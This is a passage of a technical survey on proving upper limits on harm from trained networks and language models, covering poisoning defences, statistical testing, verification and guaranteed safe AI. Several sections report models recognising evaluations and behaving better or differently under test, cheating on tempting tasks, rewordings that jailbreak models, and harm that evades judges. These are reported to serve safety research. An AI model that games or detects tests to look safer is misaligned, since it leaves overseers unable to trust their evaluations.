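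Voting gives stronger guarantees but takes more computation. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi split the training data into separate parts, train one network on each part and have the networks vote on the answer. Each poisoned example can affect only one vote, whatever loss function is used in training. If 2,000 of 3,000 networks vote for an answer, an attacker needs at least 500 poisoned examples to remove that answer's majority. Sosnin and colleagues report that, on handwritten digits, voting gave better guarantees than their own method in every test. Training 3,000 networks for the vote took about 20 hours, while their method computed its bounds in a few seconds.

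### Harm that does not come from the identified data

Differential privacy and unlearning bound harm only relative to training without the data in question. If 30% of networks trained without that data are harmful, the bound for networks trained with it is 82% at $\varepsilon=1$. Abstract gradient training can rule out harm altogether, but only if every network in the enclosure passes a separate safety check.

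Deleting examples also differs from deleting a capability. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their task from concept unlearning, which tries to remove a whole topic from a language model. A developer might delete every document known to describe how to make a dangerous chemical. If a network that never saw those documents could still work out the method from ordinary chemistry textbooks, even perfect unlearning would not remove the capability. Copies and paraphrases that the developer misses also preserve it.

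Other harms have no identifiable source in the data. For example, the game-playing agent that ignored the coin had no bad training episode to delete.

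## Bounding harm by testing the finished network

Testing the finished network counts harmful answers whatever their cause, including those that nobody can trace to particular training examples. It also needs no assumption about the loss, because the network is fixed once training ends. If the test prompts are fresh, independent draws from one source, each has the same unknown probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, taken over both the choice of prompt and the sampling of the answer. The number of harmful answers then follows a binomial distribution, however the network was trained.

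### A test without failures

The chance that $n$ tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose a developer who sees no failures claims that $p$ is at most $u$, where $(1-u)^n=0.05$. If $p$ is really above $u$, a clean result has a probability below 5%, so the developer rarely gets the chance to make the false claim. Solving for $u$ gives

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\log 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

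If a network causes no harm in 10,000 tests, its harm rate is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without harm.

This is the simplest case of a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If some tests fail, $u$ is the harm rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. With 10,000 tests, one failure raises the limit to 0.047% and five raise it to 0.105%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version that reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit. With no failures in 10,000 tests, their upper limit is 0.037%.

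If the developer accepts a probability $\delta$ of a false claim instead of 5%, the number of clean tests needed is about $\log(1/\delta)/u$.

| Limit on the harm rate | Tests for $\delta=5\%$ | Tests for $\delta$ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 69,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.1 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 21 million |

Lowering the limit on the harm rate tenfold always requires ten times as many tests, while near-certainty that the limit holds requires only seven times as many. This is unfortunate, because the risk from the harm rate grows with every query.

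The confidence level measures how reliable the test is, not how likely it is that a network that passed meets the bound. If every network a developer trains has a harm rate of 0.05%, about 0.7% of them will pass a test with 10,000 prompts, and the claim that the harm rate is at most 0.03% will be false for every network that passes.

### Choosing among checkpoints

That error becomes likely when a developer tests many networks and keeps the best. Suppose 100 checkpoints each have a harm rate just above 0.03%. Each has a 5% chance of a clean test, so if the results were independent, at least one would be clean 99.4% of the time. To keep the overall chance of a false claim at 5%, the developer can allow only a 0.05% chance for each checkpoint. The limit then rises to $\log(2{,}000)/10{,}000$, or 0.076%. Lowering it to 0.03% again takes about 25,000 prompts per checkpoint.

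It usually takes less work to choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and test only that checkpoint on another, which keeps the limit at 0.03% for 10,000 fresh prompts. The worst option is to train on the prompts that failed and run the same test again. The network could learn to refuse only those prompts, and a clean result would then provide no bound.

In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues built this separation into a class of training algorithms they called Seldonian. Such an algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the second part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's harm, and returns the candidate only if this limit is low enough. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. In one experiment, the researchers predicted the university grades of about 43,000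 students in Brazil while limiting the difference between the average errors for men and women.

The probability that such an algorithm returns a network above the harm limit is at most $\delta$, no matter how non-convex the training problem is. Like Oberman's, this bound is over training runs, but it doesn't need an energy gap. According to the table, a $\delta$ of one in a billion requires 69,000 safety prompts for a harm limit of 0.03%. But the bound only limits the chance of a harm rate above 0.03% on prompts like those in the test, and a network that is harmful only on a rare trigger could easily pass.

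In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) let the safety data influence training. To compensate, they use a pessimistic estimate of the harm probability, which assumes that the model's output changes only gradually with its input. They prove that the amount of safety data must grow in inverse proportion to the allowed harm rate, as in the formula for clean tests.

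Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the cost of selection when the options have a natural order. Suppose a filter gives each answer a risk score and the developer has to choose the score above which it blocks answers. A stricter threshold never lets more harm through. Given $n$ labelled answers and a target harm rate $a$, the developer picks the most permissive threshold for which

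$$\frac{\text{harmful answers let through}+1}{n+1}\le a.$$

With 10,000 answers and a target of 0.1%, the developer can choose a threshold that lets through up to nine harmful answers. The probability that the next answer is harmful and gets through is then at most 0.1%, even though the developer compared every possible threshold on the same data.

This guarantee holds on average over sets of labelled answers. If the scores are continuous and the unfiltered harm rate is well above the target, the true harm rate at the chosen threshold exceeds 0.1% for about 46% of such sets. Because the guarantee is an average, a target of one in a million needs only about a million clean answers instead of 3 million.

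### Test prompts, real prompts and attackers

All these bounds apply only to prompts from the same source as the test. If some kinds of request are up to 50 times as common in deployment as in the test, a limit of 0.03% becomes 1.5%. The test provides no limit for kinds of request it omits. The prompts also have to be independent. Ten thousand prompts made from 100 templates may carry little more information than 100 independent prompts, which would give a limit of about 3%.

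A test that uses only one wording of a harmful request can miss nearly all the risk, because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

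Long conversations and autonomous work are even harder to sample. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI recommends that tests match the length and variety of real runs, because its existing tests missed unwanted behaviour in a long-running model. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's account, in which the behaviour appeared only during limited internal use.

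One remedy is to sample from deployment itself, so that the test inputs are the ones users actually send. If a reviewer checks 10,000 random live conversations and finds no harm, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the harm rate for that period. But reviewers can only count harm after it has happened, and the bound may not hold next month if users ask for other things.

An attacker can defeat the bound without changing the network, because the bound assumes that prompts are drawn at random. Trying 25 rewordings and keeping the most effective one breaks that assumption. Even when the average failure rate is low, the network may fail every time on particular prompts, and ruling out such prompts requires worst-case verification.

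### The harm judge

The test counts the answers that a judge, usually another model, labels as harmful. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers at random, a limit of 0.03% rises to only 0.033%, but if it misses 90%, the limit rises to 0.3%. If the judge never detects one type of harm, the test gives no bound on that type. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection.

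When the judge labels harmless answers as harmful, it only makes an upper limit on harm too pessimistic, but these errors are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a model is dangerous. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, an answer about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi counts as harmful if it names any of three software tools. One of them, Scapy, is a general-purpose networking tool, so an answer that mentions it may give no real help with breaking in.

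### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. The best evidence is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

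The success rate depended on the model's guess about the test's purpose. Infobae reports that it was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the information in the prompt. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose and stating the wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, so part of the gap may have other causes.

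In this example the test overstated the risk, so an upper limit from it would probably have remained true. Tests can also understate risk. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. The result is tentative and concerns a single environment. If being tested reduced other kinds of harm by the factor seen in Fable 5.2, a proved limit of 0.03% in the test would correspond to about 0.15% in use.

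Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned being in a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models very rarely mentioned it, but notes that they may be aware of a test without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with conflicting results. Adding or removing models' written statements that they were being tested changed how often they took covert actions in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in another.

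A model may be able to recognize a test without writing that it has done so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. For every model, the classifier's best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. If that holds for new prompts, the two distributions of prompts must differ by at least 0.225 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. A model could in principle behave perfectly in the test and harmfully on prompts it recognized as deployment. Without further assumptions, the harm bound for deployment would then be above 22%, however many clean tests the developer had run.

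The problem of models recognizing tests is likely to grow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. That was also the right decision for bounding harm, since a clean result would have had no clear meaning.

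### Harm too rare to sample

Even if all these premises hold, running millions of tests is expensive, especially if each one is a long task. Two recent methods look for rare harm more efficiently, but neither proves that it is absent.

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of a model's possible answers to one prompt. Each branch adds a token, and the model supplies the branch's probability. The search prioritizes branches that are likely and that produce internal activations similar to those of known harmful answers. Whenever it reaches a harmful text, it adds that text's probability to a running total. The researchers assume that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues, so the total never exceeds the true probability of harm.

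When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was asked for bomb-making ingredients, ordinary sampling limited to 1,000 generated tokens found no harmful answers. At one setting, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 5.2%, while the tree search proved that the probability was at least $4.25\times10^{-7}$. At a lower temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens more strongly, the proved lower bound fell to $3.8\times10^{-19}$.

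A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but a small one does not show that it is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harm. For a similar request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the search proved a minimum of about $2\times10^{-14}$, while the upper limit from sampling was 26%. To prove a maximum of 0.03% from the tree, the search would have to find harmless answers that together make up 99.97% of the probability, and open-ended answers are far too varied for that.

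Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm instead. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample answers from this version. Each harmful answer counts with the weight

$$\frac{\text{its probability under the original model}}{\text{its probability under the unsafe model}}.$$

If 10% of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each one, the estimate is 0.01%. This technique is called importance sampling, and its estimates are correct on average as long as the unsafe model can produce every answer that the original can. In tests on five models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.01%.

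An estimate that is right on average can still be far too low in most samples. If the original model can give a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the sample will probably contain no such answers and the estimate will leave them out. When one does appear, its weight can be enormous. Angell and colleagues limit the weights by mixing the two models at each token. But even if the original model supplies 90% of the mixture, a 200-token answer can have a weight of up to $0.9^{-200}$, or about 1.4 billion.

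If half of the complete answers came from the original model, no weight could exceed 2. This would make a proved limit possible, but 10,000 harmless answers would give a limit of 0.06%, which is weaker than the limit from testing the original model alone. The unsafe model helps to find harm that resembles known harm but cannot rule out other kinds, so the method's estimate of $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4 is not a harm bound. Checking that estimate by ordinary sampling would take hundreds of billions of answers.

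### From a small test to a large deployment

A deployed model receives many more prompts than any test contains, and the worst of them may be much worse than the worst test prompt. Suppose a fraction $s$ of prompts have a harm probability above some threshold. Among $n$ independent prompts, at least one exceeds it with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

Suppose a share $s$ = 0.01% of prompts cause the network to produce harmful output. The chance of at least one such prompt is 63% among 10,000 prompts drawn independently, but only 5% among 500. Estimating $s$ from a 500-prompt test therefore requires an assumption about the kinds of prompts that the test did not sample.

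Erik Jones and colleagues took this approach in 2025 using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They extrapolated a trend in the highest harm probabilities to up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. Angell and colleagues explain that this work used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer required too much computation.

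Angell and colleagues use their own estimates for the same purpose. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment, and the test set predicted the worst-case risk well. This was an easy case because the simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both probably contained rewordings of the same requests. Such a forecast is useful for planning, but it becomes a harm bound only if someone proves that the trend continues, and a new kind of jailbreak could break the trend.

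### Bounds from the training data

Instead of collecting fresh tests, a developer can try to bound the network's error from the data that trained it. The training data are a biased test because training selected the network to do well on them. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, calculates an allowance for this selection. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

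The developer first fixes a prior $\pi$, a distribution over networks that does not depend on the training data. Training produces another distribution $\rho$, such as the trained weights plus some noise. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the $n$ training examples are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ at once,

$$\mathbb E_\rho[\text{true loss}]\ \le\ \mathbb E_\rho[\text{training loss}]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

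The bound holds for any $\rho$, however training produced it, so the training objective doesn't need to be convex. Instead, the bound is tight only if the KL divergence is small. This divergence measures how specific the result of training is compared with the prior.

Choosing among the 100 checkpoints was a simple case of the same idea. A prior that gives each checkpoint equal weight has a divergence of $\log100\approx4.6$ from the final choice. Adding this to the 3.0 for a single clean test gives the 7.6 used to calculate the limit of 0.076%.

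Full training selects from far more than 100 networks. Suppose the divergence is 10,000, there are a million training examples, and the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The formula then puts the limit 7.1 percentage points above the harm rate in training. If that rate is zero, a sharper version gives a limit of 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.03% takes about 33 million training examples. A fresh test that finds no harmful answers gives the same 0.03% limit with 10,000 examples.

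For a long time, the bounds on error were above 100% for any realistic neural network. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a bound of 16.1% for a network with 600 hidden units that sorts handwritten digits into two groups. The network's measured error was 3.4%.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published the first such result for a language model in 2024. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters so that its weights could be highly compressed, and used a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. For a network described in $b$ bits, roughly $b\log2$ then replaces the divergence in the bound. The bound on prediction loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, and the bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong was 96.4%. Lotfi and colleagues later obtained a bound for a compressed version of Llama 2 with 70 billion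 parameters by counting individual tokens, instead of whole documents, as samples. That bound covers new continuations of the texts in the training data, but not new texts.

These results are achievements in learning theory, but they do little to bound rare harm. Suppose a network gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, and each harmful answer adds 10 bits to the average loss per token on that prompt. The overall average rises by 0.001 bits, which is too small a change to detect with a bound of 12.1 bits. Lowering prediction loss also does not necessarily make the network safer, because the text it learns to predict contains harmful material.

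Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, use a PAC-Bayes bound to argue exactly this. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as a harmful activity, and a query that asks about it. Their argument assumes that:

- the training prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution
- the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and these are a small share of all texts
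- for a harmful concept, the true distribution of answers is harmful with probability at least $1-\eta$, whatever the query.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of training prompts with harmful concepts, and let $e$ be the model's average distance from the true distribution on the training prompts, plus the PAC-Bayes allowance. All of the error could fall on the harmful prompts, so the average distance there is at most $e/\alpha$. The model's average probability of a harmful answer to such prompts is therefore at least

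$$1-\eta-\frac e\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=1\%$, $\eta=10\%$ and $e=0.1\%$, a pre-trained model that predicts its data this well must give harmful answers at least 80% of the time. Better training raises this lower bound.

With $e=1\%$, the same formula gives no information. Su and colleagues estimate that the PAC-Bayes allowance is below 1, but in this example it has to be below 0.9%. They assume the divergence is proportional to the number of parameters. If the divergence equals the number of parameters, an allowance of 0.1% requires about 500,000 distinct prompts per parameter. Their printed formula leaves out the usual logarithm of $n$, but the omission matters little at this scale. More importantly, nobody can calculate $e$, because it depends on the true distribution of answers and the training data contain only samples from it.

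The conclusion is still plausible for pre-trained models, which do reproduce harmful text. For models that later receive safety training, Su and colleagues must also assume that this training leaves the harmful answers possible. Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling supports that assumption for the models they tested. But harmful answers can be possible and still extremely rare, and the PAC-Bayes bound does not limit how rare safety training can make them.

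## Verifying the finished network and the system around it

A test that finds no failures bounds the average harm over random prompts, but an attacker looks for the worst prompt. Worst-case verification proves that no input in a defined set $S$ produces a forbidden output. Like testing, it needs no assumption about the training loss. It also bounds harm on random inputs, because only inputs outside $S$ can produce a forbidden output. If 99.9% of inputs lie in $S$, the probability of a forbidden output is at most 0.1%.

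### Interval bounds on a two-unit network

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, as in Sosnin and colleagues' work, but with limits on the units' outputs instead of the weights.

Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and two ReLU units. The first unit receives $x$, the second receives $-x$, and the output is their sum:

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

Each unit receives a number between $-1$ and 1, so it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives a range of 0 to 2 for $y$. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never on at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for this connection. If outputs above 1.5 are forbidden, the network is safe, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

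Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If $x\ge0$, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1. If $x\le0$, the first outputs 0 and the second at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so $y$ is always at most 1.

A different remedy keeps track of how each unit depends on $x$. When a ReLU unit's input $z$ is between $-1$ and 1, its output is at most $(z+1)/2$, the straight line between the two ends of its graph. Therefore

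$$y\ \le\ \frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1,$$

without any splitting.

The ReLU's output is also at least 0 and at least $z$. These two lower bounds and the line above the ReLU's graph enclose the graph in a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains it. Finding the worst output that the triangles allow is a linear program, a convex problem that computers solve efficiently. This approximation of the network's input-output map is convex regardless of the shape of the loss that trained the network.

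The triangles can also be too loose. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses an example network with one input and two ReLU units that always outputs its input. We can build such a network by subtracting the second unit above from the first instead of adding them. Suppose we want to prove that the output always equals the input. At $x=0$, the triangles allow the first unit to output 0.5 and the second 0, so they cannot rule out a difference of 0.5.

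| Quantity to bound, for $x$ from $-1$ to 1 | Intervals | Triangles | Splitting into linear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output when the units are added | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest difference between output and input when they are subtracted | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Once every unit is known to be on or off, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer.

### The cost of splitting

Verifying a network with $n$ ReLU units can require checking $2^n$ cases. Katz and colleagues verified a family of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units, or up to $2\times10^{90}$ cases per network. Their algorithm first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLUs, and then repairs units whose values are inconsistent. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only if the repairs keep failing. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network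 Verification* (2017) describes this as a combination of splitting and relaxation, which the leading current tools also use.

For example, Katz and colleagues used this algorithm to prove that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. The proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in a stated range, which no finite number of tests could do.

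No known algorithm can avoid exponential cost in every case. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The reason is that such a network can encode a logic puzzle. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1-\max(0,\,1-a-b-c)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up thousands of conditions like this, and its output equals the number of conditions only if some input satisfies them all. (Extra units can force the inputs to be 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows an algorithm that is. Many practical problems are much easier than the worst case.

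The problems in an annual verification competition have grown larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 problems included these networks.

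| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

The tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily prove their properties. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. For example, the image generators are large, but only five numbers in their input can vary.

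The transformers are the most relevant to language models, but they are tiny. Their designers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The property to prove is that changing each colour value in an image by up to 1/255 does not change the classification. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 100,000 times larger, and nobody has a comparable definition of a small change to a sentence that preserves its meaning.

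Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to a property's boundary may violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

### Proving a range for the probability of harm

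If the inputs follow a known distribution, a verifier can bound the probability of a forbidden output instead of ruling it out. Suppose the input to the network that adds its two units has a standard normal distribution, and outputs above 2 are forbidden. Intervals prove that inputs between $-1$ and 1 are safe. Between 1 and 2, the second unit is off, so the output is at most 2. The same holds between $-2$ and $-1$ with the units swapped. Inputs above 2 or below $-2$ are all unsafe. The safe inputs have a total probability of 95.45%, so the probability of harm is 4.55%.

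With more inputs, some pieces remain undecided, so the result is a range of probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the pieces by sampling near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. For one collision-avoidance network with normally distributed inputs, they proved in 47 seconds that a safety property holds with probability between 98.5% and 100%. For another, the range was 92.3% to 97.2%, which proves that the network violates the property at least 2.8% of the time.

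The ranges widen quickly as inputs are added. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, one range was 65 percentage points wide. Ten thousand random samples from the same distribution would estimate the probability to within about one percentage point at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of inputs. Verification guarantees that the probability lies within its range and identifies which inputs are unsafe, but it is less precise than sampling here. Both approaches depend on the assumed distribution of inputs.

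Finding the exact set of unsafe inputs is harder still. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. The paper instead looks for boxes of inputs that almost all give the desired output. If 6,905 random points in a box all give that output, then at least 99.9% of the box does, with 99.9% confidence. This follows from the same formula as for a test with no failures. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) distinguishes having few failures near an input from having none, which matters because an attacker needs only one failure.

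### Controllers with a certificate

A controller acts repeatedly, so its safety depends on a whole sequence of outputs. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train a second network alongside the controller. This certificate $V$ gives every state of the controlled system a score, subject to four conditions:

- the score is never negative
- it is at most 1 in every starting state
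- it is at least 20 in every unsafe state
- on average it falls over time until the system reaches its goal.

A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or below and falls on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The system therefore has at least a 95% chance of reaching its goal without first entering an unsafe state.

Earlier methods train the certificate first and check the conditions afterwards. Kong and colleagues build the check into training. They divide the possible states into cells, use interval bounds to find the worst violation of each condition in each cell, and add up the violations to get the training loss. This loss is not convex in the weights, but the guarantee does not depend on how training reduces it. The conditions hold in every state if the loss reaches zero, and the developer knows there is no guarantee if it never does.

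The computation required again grows quickly with the number of variables. Kong and colleagues' certificate for a five-variable test system took 32 hours and 342,208 cells, while the earlier method they compared it with ran out of memory at three variables. They also trained a controller and certificate for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which took 23 hours. A version based on random samples handles ten variables in under two minutes, but the conditions may fail in a small part of the state space, in which case the stated probability no longer follows.

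The 95% figure applies to a set of equations with a particular kind of random disturbance, so a real aircraft in weather that the equations do not describe could have a higher risk.

### Guardrails for language models

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) verify only the last step of guardrail classifiers, because verifying a whole transformer is infeasible. The earlier steps turn the text into a list of numbers, called activations. The last step multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

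They collected the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them. The lowest possible score in a box is easy to calculate exactly, by setting each activation to whichever end of its range gives the lower score. Suppose there are two activations with weights 2 and $-1$, and in the box the first ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 3. The lowest sum is $2\times1-3=-1$, which corresponds to a score of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss some points in this box.

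All the boxes failed this check for each of three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so any box that contained them had to fail. An ordinary test on the same texts would have found these errors.

They also fitted normal distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it would flag 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

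These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but real toxic text may be distributed differently. A point in a box may not correspond to any possible text, and a new toxic text may fall outside every box. Even if the check had succeeded for Llama, it would have covered only the 23% of held-out toxic texts that fell inside a single box. Kezins and colleagues point out that the samples cover only toxicity, so the method gives no guarantee about other harms, such as help with weapons.

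### Guaranteed safe AI

The aircraft proof combines equations of motion, a definition of unsafe states and a method of checking. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same combination for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that its probability of failing is at most some small value. A simple program can then check the proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that found it.

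The proof covers the model, and a bound for the real world needs two more terms:

$$P(\text{harm})\ \le\ \varepsilon+d+h.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the proved probability of violating the specification in the model. The model error $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any event, and $h$ is the probability of harm that the specification does not forbid. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, $d$ is 1% and $h$ is 0.1%, the bound is about 1.1%, and proving a smaller $\varepsilon$ would barely lower it. Model errors also add up over time, so an error of 0.01% per step can reach 10% after 1,000 steps.

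Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model the physical world well enough for strong proofs about AI risks, especially where biology or human behaviour is involved. Supporters reply that a model can allow a wide range of outcomes, such as any wind speed up to some limit, and that this range only has to include what actually happens. The system can also monitor its surroundings and switch to a simpler, verified controller when a measurement contradicts the model. Both measures make the system more cautious and so less useful. They also work better for machines than for conversations, where no sensor detects that the model has failed.

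### A harm bound from many possible world models

A developer who is unsure which model of the world is right can keep many. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues bound the risk of each action while the system runs. Their approach is related to the guardrail in the later safety case for the Predictor. They start with a list of theories about the world and a prior probability for each, then update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

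The central assumption is that one theory on the list is true and has prior probability $p_*>0$. Unlucky data can lower the true theory's probability, but with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never falls below $\delta p_*$. This follows from the argument used for the aircraft certificate, because the reciprocal of the theory's current probability does not rise on average.

A simple version of the guardrail therefore takes the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory whose current probability is at least $\delta p_*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this is an upper limit on the true risk of every action the system ever evaluates.

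Suppose $p_*=0.001$ and $\delta=1\%$. The guardrail must consider every theory with a probability of at least one in 100,000. If a theory with a probability of one in 20,000 predicts that an action is certain to cause disaster, the guardrail blocks the action, even though that theory adds only 0.005% to the average estimate of harm.

The developer also has to choose a value for $p_*$ without knowing which theory is true. A common prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description, so a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior probability of about $10^{-301}$. A guardrail that allowed for a probability that small would have to consider extremely implausible theories and would block almost everything. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true theory is missing from the list.

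The result assumes exact Bayesian updating, so it makes no assumption about a training loss. No computer can perform exact updating for a rich list of theories, so in practice a neural network would have to approximate it. A complete harm bound would then also need a limit on the network's errors, which brings back the difficulties of non-convex training.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would leave $h$, the harm that the specification permits. Engineers can state some limits precisely. In one problem from the 2026 competition, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the specification limits how far voltages, power flows and generator output can exceed their permitted ranges. But nobody has a comparably precise definition of manipulation or of a gradual loss of human control. A specification that ruled out every action that might contribute to such harms would also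 rule out most useful actions.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI answer that the approach is useful even if it covers only narrow tasks with clear limits. They add that AI systems could help experts write and criticize specifications. These replies are reasonable for a power grid, but they don't provide a harm bound for a general-purpose assistant whose users can ask for anything.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began with a budget of £59 million. ARIA originally planned to build mathematical tools for models, specifications and proofs, develop AI that uses them, and demonstrate the result in areas such as energy. It has since shifted the focus towards the tools. The programme has not published a proved limit on the probability of harm from a general-purpose AI system.

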